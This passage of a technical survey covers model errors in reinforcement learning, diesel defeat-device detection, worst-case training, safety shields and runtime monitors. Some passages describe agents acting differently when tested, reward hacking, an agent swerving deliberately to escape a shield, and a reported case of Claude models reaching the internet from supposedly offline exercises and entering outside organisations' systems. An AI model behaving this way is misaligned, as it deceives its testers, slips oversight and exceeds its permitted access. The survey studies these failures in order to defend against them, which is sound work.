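Dann and colleagues prove that finding the worst policy reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent acts in the real system and is rewarded at each step according to the size of the model's prediction error. The highest total reward it can get, multiplied by a constant, is an upper limit on the gap for every policy. The constant exists only if expected reward changes gradually from state to state, and a penalty for crossing a line can make it change abruptly. A neural network called the critic estimates the errors by learning to distinguish real next states from predicted ones.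 The model then trains on the data the agent has collected, and the process repeats.

Dann and colleagues also prove that the game converges instead of cycling. The proof applies to the average over all rounds, and requires both players to do nearly as well on average as their best fixed choice in hindsight. It also changes the game slightly, by penalising test data that are far from a chosen starting distribution. Neural networks are not generally guaranteed to learn this well. Even if the game converges, v may still be large. If no model in the class is accurate, the game ends with the least exploitable one. The bound on the final model still contains κ, and it is useless if the collected data miss the states that an exploiting policy would visit.

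In a small demonstration, an agent had to pass through a gap in a wall, where a strong wind blew. Random test data mostly missed the gap. The critic found the model's largest errors there, and later rounds focused on the gap until the model predicted the wind correctly.

On five simulated control tasks, the method reduced prediction errors in the most sensitive regions by factors of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum task, the average error over all states rose from 0.055 to 0.076 because the model became less accurate outside those regions. The comparison favors the method because the standard model was trained only on initial data that under-represented the sensitive regions, while the game collected more data.

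In a second, fairer experiment, both methods could take a million steps in the real environment, and a new policy then trained entirely inside each finished simulator. Policies trained in the game's simulators came close to the best possible real reward in all four tasks. The comparison method, which collected its data with a reward-seeking agent, produced simulators that yielded useless policies in three of the four. So building a simulator from one reward-seeking policy's data did not make it safe for training another.

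The "real" environments were also physics simulators, where a crash does no damage. On a real road, an agent rewarded for the model's errors would learn to look for ice and skid on it.

### Systems that behave differently under test

All these methods assume that the real system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. In 2015 it emerged that car makers had broken this assumption in millions of diesel cars by installing software that reduced exhaust cleaning outside the official emissions test. Researchers call such hidden functions software doping. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2020) explains that cheating was easy because the only test cycle was a fixed speed profile that cars followed on rollers under strictly defined conditions.

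A simple definition of honest software requires it to treat equivalent standard inputs alike. As *Facets of Software Doping* (2018) points out, the cheating software satisfies this definition, which places no demands on driving outside the official test. Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore test for a stronger property called robust cleanness, which requires nearby inputs to give nearby outputs. If v and o are the speed and emissions in the official test, and v′ and o′ those in another drive, then for every time t

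if |v′(s) − v(s)| ≤ a at all times s up to t, then |o′(t) − o(t)| ≤ b

where a and b are tolerances. If the car can react in several ways, each possible output of one drive needs a nearby partner in the other. Testers need neither the source code nor a model from the manufacturer. The car's own behaviour in the official test, together with the tolerances, defines a specification, and they can check the car against it with ordinary ioco tests.

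Biewer and colleagues tested a diesel van on rollers, with a set to 15 km/h and b to 180 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The van emitted 180 mg/km on the official cycle and 204 when the driver accelerated harder. It emitted 584 when they added a wave to the speed profile that changed the speed by less than 14 km/h.

The team repeated the official cycle in November 2020, measured 182 mg/km on average, and tried further variations:

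| Test drive | Nitrogen oxides (mg/km) | Largest speed difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phases in a different order, run 1 | 392 | 3 km/h | Fails |
| Phases in a different order, run 2 | 316 | 3 km/h | Passes |
| Second of two cycles in a row, run 1 | 382 | Under 15 km/h | Fails |
| Second of two cycles in a row, run 2 | 408 | 25 km/h | Does not count |
| Wave added, run 1 | 483 | 18 km/h | Does not count |
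| Wave added, run 2 | 632 | 13 km/h | Fails |

Two runs with high emissions did not count because the human driver strayed too far from the profile. Accelerating a second late can cause a large difference in speed at that moment, so the 2020 definition also allows small shifts in time.

The tests show that this van's emissions rose sharply after small changes in driving, but not why, and the researchers chose the tolerances themselves. The property also compares a car only with itself, so a car that pollutes heavily everywhere satisfies it. This van exceeded the legal limit of 80 mg/km even on the official cycle. Passing every test also does not prove that a car is clean, because a test shows only one of the ways the car might have reacted.

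A fixed tolerance places no limit on emissions once the speed differs by more than 15 km/h. In *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) instead make the output tolerance depend on the size of the input difference. For example, if the tolerance were 12 mg/km for each km/h of difference, a drive within 5 km/h of the official one could emit at most 60 mg/km more. They also search automatically for the test drives most likely to fail.

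An agent could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it, if it earns reward for passing tests that it can distinguish from normal use. Testers could look for this in the same way, by changing a test slightly and comparing the results. They would have to allow for decisions that should change abruptly, such as whether to stop at a yellow light, which can depend on a single metre.

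They would also have to vary whatever the system might use to recognise a test. The tolerance for the van applied only to speed, so a road drive at exactly the official speeds should have produced similar emissions. But all the drives in 2019 and 2020 were on rollers, so software that recognised the rollers could have passed every one.

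## How can measured gaps be built into training?

Suppose conformance tests have shown that the real car can brake at 4 to 6 m/s², depending on the road. Engineers could use this result to reject the policy that brakes 33.3 metres before the line, but they would still need a better policy. They can also use the measurement in training, by reducing the agent's reward or preventing it from acting where the model might be wrong. Every known way of doing this reduces performance somewhat, and most still leave the agent something to exploit.

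### Training for the worst model in a set

Engineers can give the training program a set of models, containing every one that the tests have not ruled out. The program scores each policy in all of them and keeps the policy whose lowest score is highest:

max over policies π of ( min over models M in the set of J_M(π) )

For the car, the set contains every braking strength from 4 to 6 m/s². A policy that brakes from 33.3 metres crosses the line in every model except the one with the strongest braking, so its lowest score includes the penalty. The best policy now brakes from 50 metres. If the engineers also allow for packed snow at 2 m/s², the best policy brakes from 100 metres. This caution makes the car take longer to stop on every dry road. Measured from the 100-metre mark, the policies that brake from 33.3, 50 and 100 metres take 6.7, 7.5 and 10 seconds to stop, respectively.

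If the real system behaves like one of the models in the set, a policy's real reward can't be lower than its lowest score across those models. If training uses that score in place of J_model, the error e(π) is never positive. Training may still reject a good policy because one model gives it a low score, but it can't choose a policy whose score exceeds its real reward. In principle, this removes model exploitation as long as the set contains the real system.

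Training an agent on its average reward across the same models is a weaker safeguard than training it on the worst case. Suppose one simulator in a hundred has a wet road, and the penalty for crossing the line equals 60 seconds of delay. Braking from 33.3 metres instead of 50 saves 0.83 seconds on every run and adds an average penalty of 0.6 seconds, so an agent trained on the average brakes late. An agent trained on the worst case brakes from 50 metres, however rare the wet road is.

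Worst-case training still pushes the policy to the edge of the set. If the true braking strength is 3.9 m/s² instead of 4, the car that starts braking 50 metres from the line crosses it at 3.2 m/s. Kinds of effects that the set leaves out do more damage. If the brakes respond half a second late, the car has only 40 metres left when it starts to slow, and on the wet road it crosses the line at 8.9 m/s.

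### A robot arm that became unstable

In *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) tried worst-case design on a real six-joint robot arm. Each joint has a controller that compares the planned position and speed with the measured ones and corrects the difference. Two numbers, called gains, set how strongly it corrects. A program chose the gains that minimised the largest tracking error the joint could reach, while requiring the model's ranges to contain all the test data and the corrections to stay within what the motor could deliver.

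The tests consisted of 33 minutes and 20 seconds of movement. Liu and colleagues treated every 4-millisecond sample as the start of a new test, which gave them 497,880 test cases per joint. They compared six models, some of which included the short delay in communication between the controller and the joint. All six fitted the data, because the method widens a model's ranges until the model fits.

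These are the results for the first joint. The frequency determines the gains, and the strength of the position correction grows with the square of the frequency. Liu and colleagues collected the data with a hand-tuned frequency of 20.

| Model | Predicted size of the error | Chosen frequency | On the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint only, no delay | 0.16 | 100 | Unstable |
| Joint, speed estimator and delay | 0.37 | 19 | New data fitted the model |

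The controller derived from the model without a delay corrected position errors 25 times as strongly as the hand-tuned one. Its predicted score was better, but it made the real arm unstable. As with the weaving car in the previous section, strong corrections appeared to have no drawback because the model left out a delay.

This is the closest to a complete demonstration of exploitation in a formal model. The program optimised a controller against a model with a formal guarantee, the controller failed on hardware, and the delay missing from the model explains both the high predicted score and the failure. Adding the delay and optimising again removed the behaviour, so the case passes the repair test. But the program adjusted two gains per joint by numerical optimisation, and no agent learned by trial and error. Liu and colleagues also did not score intermediate controllers on the real arm,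 so there are no curves of predicted and real scores to compare.

Liu and colleagues give two reasons why half a million test cases did not prevent it. Reachset conformance to a stable model does not guarantee that the real system is stable, and the tests did not excite the behaviour that mattered. Wider ranges did not prevent it either. On the original data, the ranges for the first joint were about 15 times as wide in total without the delay as in the full model.

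The program also had some freedom to choose a model that made its gains look better. It set the width of each uncertain term together with the gains, so it used the worst case within each model but the best case across all the models that fitted the data. For one model of the first joint, fitting the data alone gave an uncertainty in acceleration of 1.45. When the program also chose the gains, it reduced that uncertainty to zero and attributed the differences to another term.

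To deal with this problem, Liu and colleagues run the robot with the new controller, check whether the new data fit the model, and if not, add the data and optimise again. The full model passed on all six joints after one round. A model with the delay but without the speed estimator needed a second round for two joints. The loop ends when a validation movement produces no data outside the ranges, so it does not establish a failure rate for other movements. The procedure also requires running each untested controller on the robot, and Liu and colleagues warn that deliberately testing unstable behaviour could endanger the hardware and its operator.

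*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning with a learned model. A neural network predicts the next state, and conformal prediction puts a range around the prediction. Reachability analysis carries these ranges forward over a fixed number of steps and checks, at a chosen confidence level, whether the system stays in its safe set. A second network approximates the ranges so that training can adjust the policy directly to keep them inside the safe set. Training also uses an ordinary learning algorithm to raise the reward.

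A policy that has changed since the calibration runs needs new ranges. Training could also exploit the second network by favouring policies for which its ranges are too narrow. Engineers can detect this by checking the finished policy against newly calibrated ranges.

### Requiring a margin

A margin is simpler than a set. Engineers keep a single model and treat a run as unsafe in training unless it clears the limit by more than the measured gap. For the wet road, they might use the earlier margin of 17 metres, which suits a speed of 20 m/s. At that speed the result is almost the same as with worst-case training, but at other speeds it isn't:

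| Approach speed | Braking starts, with the margin | Distance needed on the wet road | Result on the wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 25.3 m before the line | 12.5 m | Stops 12.8 m early |
| 20 m/s | 50.3 m | 50 m | Stops 0.3 m early |
| 30 m/s | 92 m | 112.5 m | Crosses at 12.8 m/s |

The margin wastes distance at low speed and is too small at high speed, because the gap grows with the square of the speed. An agent rewarded for saving time will tend to arrive at 30 m/s, where the margin fails, if the rules allow it. A set of braking strengths avoids this weakness because the stopping distance in every model grows with speed as it should. Engineers who prefer a margin should measure the gap at every speed the agent can reach, or limit its speed to the range they have tested.

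Margins can also apply to actions. Liu and colleagues divided each motor's capacity between the planned movement and the controller's corrections. The second joint could accelerate at up to 7.27 rad/s², and they reserved 3 rad/s² for the plan and 4.27 for the controller. The planner therefore cannot use the force that the controller needs to handle disturbances.

After training, engineers can check how far a system can differ from its model before the policy fails. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, search for the smallest change in a system's parameters that makes a trained controller break its specification. An outer search proposes changes, such as a factor that multiplies a car's steering commands, and an inner search looks for a run that violates the specification under each change. In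 the braking example, the policy that brakes from 33.3 metres fails if the brakes are any weaker than 6 m/s², while the one that brakes from 50 metres tolerates brakes as weak as 4 m/s².

If the smallest harmful change lies inside the measured gap, engineers should retrain the policy. If it lies outside, the result is encouraging, but the search may have missed a smaller harmful change. The search varies only the listed parameters, so it would not have found the delay in the robot arm unless delay was among them. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues add that the usual ways of training a robust policy, including randomised simulators, generally give no formal guarantee of this kind of tolerance.

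### Blocking actions during training

A shield works on actions instead of scores. The best-known design for formal models is justified speculative control, which Fulton and Platzer presented in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018). It uses two formulas that a theorem prover derives from the verified model. One checks whether an action obeys the proved control rule. The other checks whether the last transition, from one state through an action to the next state, is one that the model allows. At every step:

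1. If the last transition fits the model, the agent must choose among the actions that the control rule permits.
2. If it does not fit, the agent may choose any action.

Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model is accurate, every state the agent reaches is safe, during training as well as afterwards. If the model turns out to be inaccurate, the proof no longer applies, and an action that the model counts as unsafe may be the one that avoids a crash. The restriction is therefore lifted in that case.

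They tested the method on a simulated car that follows another. After 100,000 training steps, they started each policy from 12,848 states in which a crash was avoidable:

| Training | Crashes | Loses the car in front | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the shield | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without it | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

A proof of safety doesn't ensure that the agent drives well. The shield prevented every crash, but the car still fell behind from 96% of the starting states. The shield probably didn't cause the poor driving, because the unshielded agent followed steadily even less often.

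In a second experiment, the simulator occasionally moved the cars closer together, which the model did not allow, so the theorem no longer applied. Even so, only five starting states led to a crash with the shield, compared with 10,561 without it. A variant that rewarded the agent for returning to states consistent with the model had slightly fewer crashes under the largest disturbances (34 instead of 41).

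Those disturbances were random, so the agent could not cause them. If it could, the second rule would give it a way to escape the shield. For example, if a sharp swerve produced a transition that the model does not allow, the agent could take any action at the next step, including a high-reward one that the shield would have blocked. Training would favour the swerve because the model is wrong about it. Rewarding a return to modelled states makes the swerve less attractive but doesn't rule it out.

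The shield also doesn't help the braking car. It lets the car drive at full speed until 33.3 metres remain, and up to that point the car's motion fits the model perfectly. The wet road first shows up in a transition when the agent brakes. By then the car needs 50 metres to stop, so no action, permitted by the shield or not, can prevent the crossing.

Switching the shield off too readily is also a practical problem. When Prebet and colleagues added this kind of shield to their motorway network, the simulator differed from the formal model so often that the second rule would have disabled the shield in most states. They therefore replaced the check on transitions with a looser one, which tested only whether the current state lay in the region covered by the proof. Even with this check, they had to widen the permitted speeds, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the specified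 limits. The shielded network's crash-free runs show that a shield can work despite many small mismatches, but the looser check no longer detects when the car moves in a way that the proof excludes.

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton et al., 2020) extended shielding to agents that see only images. A separate network finds the positions of dangerous objects, and the control rule adds a margin ε to allow for the network's errors. Whenever the agent proposes an unsafe action, the shield replaces it with a random safe one. The agents never entered an unsafe state during training in four simulated environments, including some where the highest-reward policy is unsafe.

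The proof behind this assumes that the position errors never exceed ε, that a safe action is always available, and that the model allows everything the environment can do. Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild. For a real system, a model gap is a failure of the last assumption, and no finite number of tests can establish that the assumption holds.

Agents trained this way may also come to depend on the shield. The shield replaces unsafe actions outside the agent, so the learning algorithm credits the result to the action the agent proposed. Training therefore does not discourage unsafe proposals that lead to good replacements, and the policy may be unsafe if engineers remove the shield afterward.

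### Starting cautiously and learning the model

A shield built for the worst road slows the agent more than necessary on all the others. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fulton and Platzer start with several candidate models, each with its own proof, and permit only actions that are safe in all of them. After every step, they discard the candidates that are inconsistent with the observed transition. If at least one candidate is accurate, it is never discarded, so the agent never enters an unsafe state.

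With candidate braking strengths of 4, 5 and 6 m/s², the car must at first be ready to brake from 50 metres. If it brakes hard for a moment at 150 metres and slows at 6 m/s², the other two candidates are ruled out, and it may wait until 33.3 metres to brake. An active version of the algorithm prioritises such experiments, choosing only actions that are safe in every remaining model. This solves the problem of the wet road, which the single-model shield detects too late.

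Fulton and Platzer compared the two methods in simulated car-following, where an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and changed from one episode to the next. Over 1,000 episodes, the method with several candidate models had no crashes, while justified speculative control had 204 and earned less reward. Engineers don't have to write every candidate model by hand, because the paper also describes programs that alter a model, for example by adding a disturbance, and change the control rule and the proof to match.

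If every candidate model is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. Once the observations have refuted them all, every action counts as "safe in all remaining models" because none remain, so the published algorithm blocks nothing. A safer design would fall back on a cautious controller.

Discarding a model is also permanent. If the road is dry at 150 metres and wet at 40, the test braking has already eliminated the wet-road model that the car needs. In an environment with an intersection followed by a pedestrian crossing, Fulton and Platzer restored all the candidate models when the car moved between tasks. This works when a clear event marks the change, but there may be no such event when a car reaches a wet patch.

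Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, replace the list of candidates with bounds that tighten as data arrive. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point. The driver commands an acceleration u, and the train actually accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The proof is about the bounds instead of particular values. If B is the strongest braking that the driver can command, the shield relies on a braking rate of only

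(lowest possible θ) × B − (highest possible φ)

Suppose B is 6 m/s², θ is at least 0.75 and φ is at most 0.5. The shield assumes braking of 4 m/s², so a train at 20 m/s must start braking 50 metres before the point. If measurements show that θ is at least 0.95 and φ is at most 0.2, the shield assumes 5.5 m/s² and the train can wait until 36.4 metres before the point. Feng and colleagues require that tighter bounds can only add safe states, so new information never leaves the train in a state from which it can't stop.

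They estimate θ by comparing pairs of measurements with different commands and dividing the difference in acceleration by the difference in command. This also divides the measurement noise by the difference in command, so the estimate is imprecise when the two commands are similar. Because the noise is random, the bounds hold only with a certain probability, and every new estimate uses up part of the failure probability that the engineers allow. Feng and colleagues also let agents learn when an estimate is worth using some of that probability.

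The statistics are sound as long as the formula θu + φ is right, but tyres on a wet road do not follow it. A car that can brake at no more than 4 m/s² still brakes exactly as commanded up to that limit, so an agent that brakes gently would collect data that perfectly fit θ = 1 and φ = 0. The shield would then be based on the full 6 m/s² and allow the car to start braking as late as 33.3 metres away. The framework can handle more complicated unknowns, such as a slope that varies along the track by a limited amount per metre, but an expert has to choose the form.

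### Keeping the policy near tested behaviour

Engineers can also leave the model as it is and make it unprofitable for the agent to go where nobody has tested it. One way is to subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

modified reward = R(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u measures how uncertain the model is, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With learned models, u is often the disagreement among several networks trained on the same data. MOReL, a 2020 method for learning from recordings, ended the simulated episode with a large penalty as soon as the networks disagreed too much. The transferability approach, an older idea from evolutionary robotics, used a few trials on the real robot to predict how differently each simulated behaviour would turn out in reality. It searched for behaviours with a high score and a small predicted difference.

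A formal model has no networks that could disagree, so engineers have to define u from test results. If they measured braking only up to 20 m/s, for example, they could end every episode in which the car goes faster. They would have to choose the final penalty carefully. If the agent loses one point for every second until it stops, and the episode ends at 20.1 m/s without a further penalty, the agent learns to accelerate. When the penalty was too large in Singh's work with walking robots, one policy stood still. Disagreement also doesn't reveal errors that all the networks share. For example, networks trained on recordings without falls can all predict that a toppling robot stays upright.

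Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, penalise distance from a base policy whose behaviour people already trust. They study wrong rewards, not wrong transition models. They define a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy does.

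To measure distance, they compare how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. For each combination, take the new policy's frequency divided by the base policy's, subtract one and square the result. The average over what the base policy does is the chi-squared divergence, χ². If r is the correlation, and each gain over the base policy is in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy, then

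true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ) / r

The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with that reward. The remainder averages zero under the base policy, and a policy at distance χ² from it can raise that average by at most √χ² standard deviations. Training on the proxy gain minus the square-root term therefore raises a lower bound on the true gain.

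Suppose the base driver brakes hard 2% of the time, r is 0.9, and χ² compares only how often each policy brakes hard. A policy that brakes hard 10% of the time has a χ² of about 0.33, and its proxy gain must exceed 0.25 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any improvement. A policy that always brakes hard has a χ² of 49, and its proxy gain must exceed about 3.1 standard deviations.

Developers of language models commonly use a different penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' choices of action. But this grows only with the logarithm of the frequency ratio, so behaviour that the base policy shows once in a million steps adds about 14 to the penalty instead of a million. It also does not measure where the actions lead, although many small changes in a policy's choices can take it into states that the base policy hardly ever reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues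 tested both penalties in simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose control, and in training a language model on human feedback. Penalising differences in visited states gave a higher true reward in all four settings. In some of them, no strength of the action-based penalty both prevented hacking and allowed much improvement.

Their theorem does not cover errors in the transition model, but the same reasoning gives a limit on them. If the model's one-step error has mean m and standard deviation s over the tested behaviour, its mean over a new policy's behaviour in the model is at most m + s√χ². The version of the simulation lemma that averages the error over the states a policy visits can convert this into a limit on the error in total reward. The penalty controls the quantity that made clean test results uninformative in the previous section, since χ² + 1 is the factor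 κ averaged over the new policy's behaviour.

The penalty keeps the agent from improving much on the tested behaviour. If the test driver always brakes from 60 metres, a policy that brakes from 50 metres visits states the driver never did, so χ² is infinite, even though that policy is safe and faster. Engineers can loosen this limit by testing a wider range of behaviour. The penalty also doesn't help with variables that nobody recorded, such as the state of the road.

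### Shortening the horizon

A shorter planning horizon gives one-step errors less time to add up, which lowers the largest possible reversal. Engineers need only change the discount factor, but the agent then gives less weight to distant dangers. If a car travelling at 20 m/s should start braking 50 metres before the line, it must act 2.5 seconds ahead, or 25 steps at ten steps a second. With an effective horizon of five steps, a penalty of 1,000 at the line counts as less than 4 at that point, so the agent may brake too late even if the model is perfect.

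Training can use short simulated runs and still account for long-term reward. Each run starts from a state recorded on the real system and lasts only a few steps, and an estimate learned from real data stands in for all later reward. Model errors then accumulate over only those few steps, but the agent can exploit errors in the estimate instead, and the recorded states must include the ones that matter.

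A shield also makes a short planning horizon less dangerous. The braking car's control rule restricts the next action to prevent a crash that could happen several seconds later, and the proof covers trips of any length. The agent can then plan two seconds ahead for comfort and speed while the shield keeps enough distance to stop. The shield's model must still have the correct braking strength.

### Comparing the methods

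| Method | Guarantee | Data needed | Performance lost | What training can still exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over a set | Real reward is at least the lowest score, if the set contains the real system | Ranges measured under the new policy | In the example, 0.8 s per stop for 4–6 m/s² and 3.3 s for 2–6 | Effects the set leaves out, such as a delay |
| Margin | Safety while the gap is smaller than the margin | Largest output difference in all conditions the agent can reach | Distance or force held back even where the model is accurate | Conditions in which the gap grows |
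| Shield with one model | Safety during and after training, if the model is accurate | A check of every transition | Whatever the proof forbids unnecessarily | Errors that show too late, and rewards outside the proof |
| Shield that learns | The same, if a candidate or the assumed formula is right | Measurements during operation | Caution at the start | Changes after the shield has relaxed |
| Staying near tested behaviour | A limit on the average error | A record of tested behaviour and its errors | Improvements that need new behaviour | Variables nobody recorded |
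| Shorter horizon | A smaller worst reversal | Largest one-step error | Foresight | Errors with quick effects |

Few of these methods have been tested on real machines. Fulton and Platzer, Hunt and colleagues, and Prebet and colleagues ran their experiments in simulation, where the programmers decided how the "real" system would differ from the model. Liu and colleagues used a real robot arm, and *SPiDR* also included hardware tests. Training in randomised simulators can produce policies that violate a safety constraint, so *SPiDR* makes the constraint stricter where the simulators disagree. Policies trained this way satisfied the constraint on the real machines.

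## What can a monitor catch after deployment?

Engineers can measure a model's errors before they release a policy, but the real system can change afterwards, as when roads get wet or brakes wear out. A runtime monitor keeps comparing the real system with the model while the policy is in use. Its data come from the situations the deployed policy brings about, which earlier tests can miss. However, it may detect an error only after the damage has happened.

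### From a proof to a check on live data

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) showed how to turn a verified model into a formula that a computer can evaluate during operation. The formula relates the values before a step to the values after it. If it is true, the model allows the step.

For the toy car, the derivation starts with a question: can the control rule `v := *; ?(p + T·v > 0)` lead from the old values p and v to the new values p⁺ and v⁺? A theorem prover replaces the instructions one at a time:

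1. "Choose any velocity" becomes "there is a number v".
2. The test becomes a condition on that number, p + T·v > 0.
3. The run has to end at the new values, so v = v⁺ and p = p⁺.

Only v⁺ itself can satisfy the third condition, so the prover substitutes it for v and gets

p + T·v⁺ > 0 and p⁺ = p

This is the controller monitor, which now contains only arithmetic. Prebet and colleagues give the same formula with an extra condition that the controller resets its clock. The model monitor also covers the physical dynamics. It adds the condition t⁺ ≤ T, where t⁺ is the time since the last decision, and replaces p⁺ = p with p⁺ = p + t⁺·v⁺.

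Suppose again that the car is at 10 metres and T is one second:

| Event | Monitor that reacts | Car's position at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The controller proposes −11 m/s | Controller monitor, because 10 − 11 is negative | 10 m |
| It proposes −9 m/s but next runs after 1.2 s | Model monitor, because t⁺ exceeds T | −0.8 m |
| It proposes −9 m/s but the car moves at −10.5 m/s | Model monitor, because the car should be at 1 m | −0.5 m |

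The first alarm comes before the car moves, so a safe action can replace the bad one. The other two come after the car has crossed the line. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove that, within the model, a fallback can always correct the bad action. When the physical world departs from the model, a monitor can detect this only from the effects, which is too late to prevent it.

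*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) automatically generates a program that puts both checks around any controller, including a neural network. In each cycle, the program gets an action from the controller and tests it with the controller monitor. It carries out the action if it passes and a fallback otherwise. It then reads the sensors and applies the model monitor, signaling an error if that check fails. Because computers round numbers, the program calculates with intervals that contain the exact values. Bohrer and colleagues ran the generated program on ordinary robot hardware.

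Engineers can add a monitor to a policy that was trained without one. In *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) warns that the policy may perform worse, because the monitor's overrides put it in an environment it never trained in.

### Harmless mismatches and slow drift

A step that the model does not allow may still be safe. Platzer's example is a model of a ball that loses no speed when it bounces, with a proof that the ball never rises above its starting height. A real ball loses speed at every bounce, so it violates both monitors even though it never rises above its starting height. An operator who sees many alarms like this may start to ignore them.

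The monitor can instead check only the facts that the safety proof uses. If the toy car is driving towards the line, the proof requires only that it end no closer to the line than p + T·v⁺, so a car that moves more slowly than commanded causes no alarm. Mitsch and Platzer derive such monitors for systems whose equations have no simple solution.

A monitor must also tolerate some sensor noise, and small errors can add up within that tolerance. Suppose a sensor measures another aircraft's constant speed to within 0.1 and gives readings of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.75. Two readings of a constant speed can differ by up to 0.2, so a monitor that compares only neighbouring readings accepts all three, even though the first and last differ by 0.25.

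Mitsch and Platzer also describe a monitor that keeps a running range of the speeds consistent with every reading so far. The first reading puts the true speed between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second narrows this to between 0.5 and 0.6. The third would require a speed of at least 0.65, so no constant speed fits all three readings and the monitor raises an alarm. Storing the range takes almost no memory. The same method could detect brakes that fade a little with each stop, provided that the sensor stays within its stated error.

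### Scoring a model's predictions

A yes-or-no check works poorly if the model assigns probabilities. For example, one brake failure does not refute a model that predicts a failure in 1% of stops. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) therefore grades the model's predictions over time. The paper uses "alignment" to mean agreement between a model and the system it describes, not between an AI system and human values.

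Before each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next state. The monitor then scores this prediction against the state that occurs. One choice of score is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the result. The result counts as 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for every other state. The score ranges from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for a wrong prediction made with certainty. It is "proper", meaning that no prediction has a lower expected score than the true probabilities.

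Suppose the model says that a coin lands heads 80% of the time, but the coin is actually fair. Heads scores 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08, and tails scores 0.8² + 0.8², or 1.28. Five tosses might go like this:

| Toss | Heads | Tails | Heads | Tails | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Average so far | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

If the model were right, the expected score would be 0.32. For a fair coin it is 0.68. The average of 0.80 looks bad for the model, but five tosses prove little. The monitor therefore reports an interval of the average plus or minus

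ε = [ √(2.13·N·g + 1.76·σ²·g²) + 1.33·σ·g ] / t

Here t is the number of observations, σ is the range of the score (2 in this case), and N is the sum of the squared differences between each score and the average of the scores before it. The term g depends on the permitted error probability and grows very slowly with N. For an error probability of 5%, g stays between about 4 and 10 in the examples here.

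After five tosses, ε is more than 4, so the interval covers every possible score. After about 150 tosses, the interval has typically shrunk enough to exclude 0.32, and after 1,000 tosses, ε is about 0.10.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid when the number of observations is fixed in advance. A monitor that recalculates the interval after every step has another chance to be wrong each time, and will eventually raise a false alarm. Henzinger and colleagues' interval has at most a 5% chance of ever missing the true average, however long the run. It requires almost no assumptions about the system, but the guarantee covers only the predictions made so far.

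The calculation is fast. On a laptop, one step took 197 microseconds with ten possible outcomes and 259 with a million.

### Which of two models is better?

The average score is hard to interpret without a comparison. A perfect model of a fair coin scores 0.5 and a perfect model of a two-headed coin scores 0, so a high score may come from a random system or from a bad model. Henzinger and colleagues' comparative monitor runs a second model alongside the first and tracks the difference between their scores. Once the whole interval for that difference lies on one side of zero, the monitor identifies the better model. In the coin example, it would take about 650 tosses to establish that the fair-coin model is better than the 80% model.

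Henzinger and colleagues tested this on eight systems from the benchmark suite of PRISM, a tool for checking probabilistic models. They distorted each system's probabilities in two ways and compared the distorted models with four others, ranging from the true probabilities to a uniform guess over all states. They ran each comparison five times, for up to 1,000 steps.

In tests on simulated systems, one distortion made rare transitions common and common ones rare. The monitor always identified the reference model as better, after 29 to 78 observations on average. The other distortion added random noise, and the monitor reached a conclusion in 28 of the 32 comparisons, after 63 to 562 observations on average. In three of the other four, it could not distinguish the noisy model from the true probabilities.

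An error too small for the monitor to detect in 1,000 steps can still make a model rank policies in the wrong order, so an undecided comparison does not show that the remaining error is harmless.

### Errors that an average hides

Suppose a model gives a fault a one-in-a-million chance at each step, but the fault actually happens once in a thousand steps. Steps without the fault score almost 0 and steps with it score almost 2, so the average score is about 0.002. The monitor needs nearly 40,000 steps to distinguish this model from a correct one, and by then the fault has happened nearly 40 times.

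A monitor that watched only for this fault could raise an alarm the first time it appeared, because if the model were right, the chance of seeing the fault in the first thousand steps would be 0.1%.

Krentsel and colleagues describe a real case in which the assumption that agents had no internet access failed, though rarely. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models attempted security exercises that were supposed to be offline. In three of them, the models reached the internet through a misconfigured environment and entered the production systems of three organisations. An average over all runs would hardly have changed, but an alarm triggered by any outside connection could have gone off at the first one.

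Henzinger and colleagues give an example where one rare transition invalidates a safety result. In their model, the system has a 90% chance of ending up in a group of safe states that it can never leave. The real system can leave the group, so it eventually reaches an unsafe state. It also makes another transition that the model lacks, but that one is harmless because it stays inside the group. An unweighted average gives both missing transitions the same weight.

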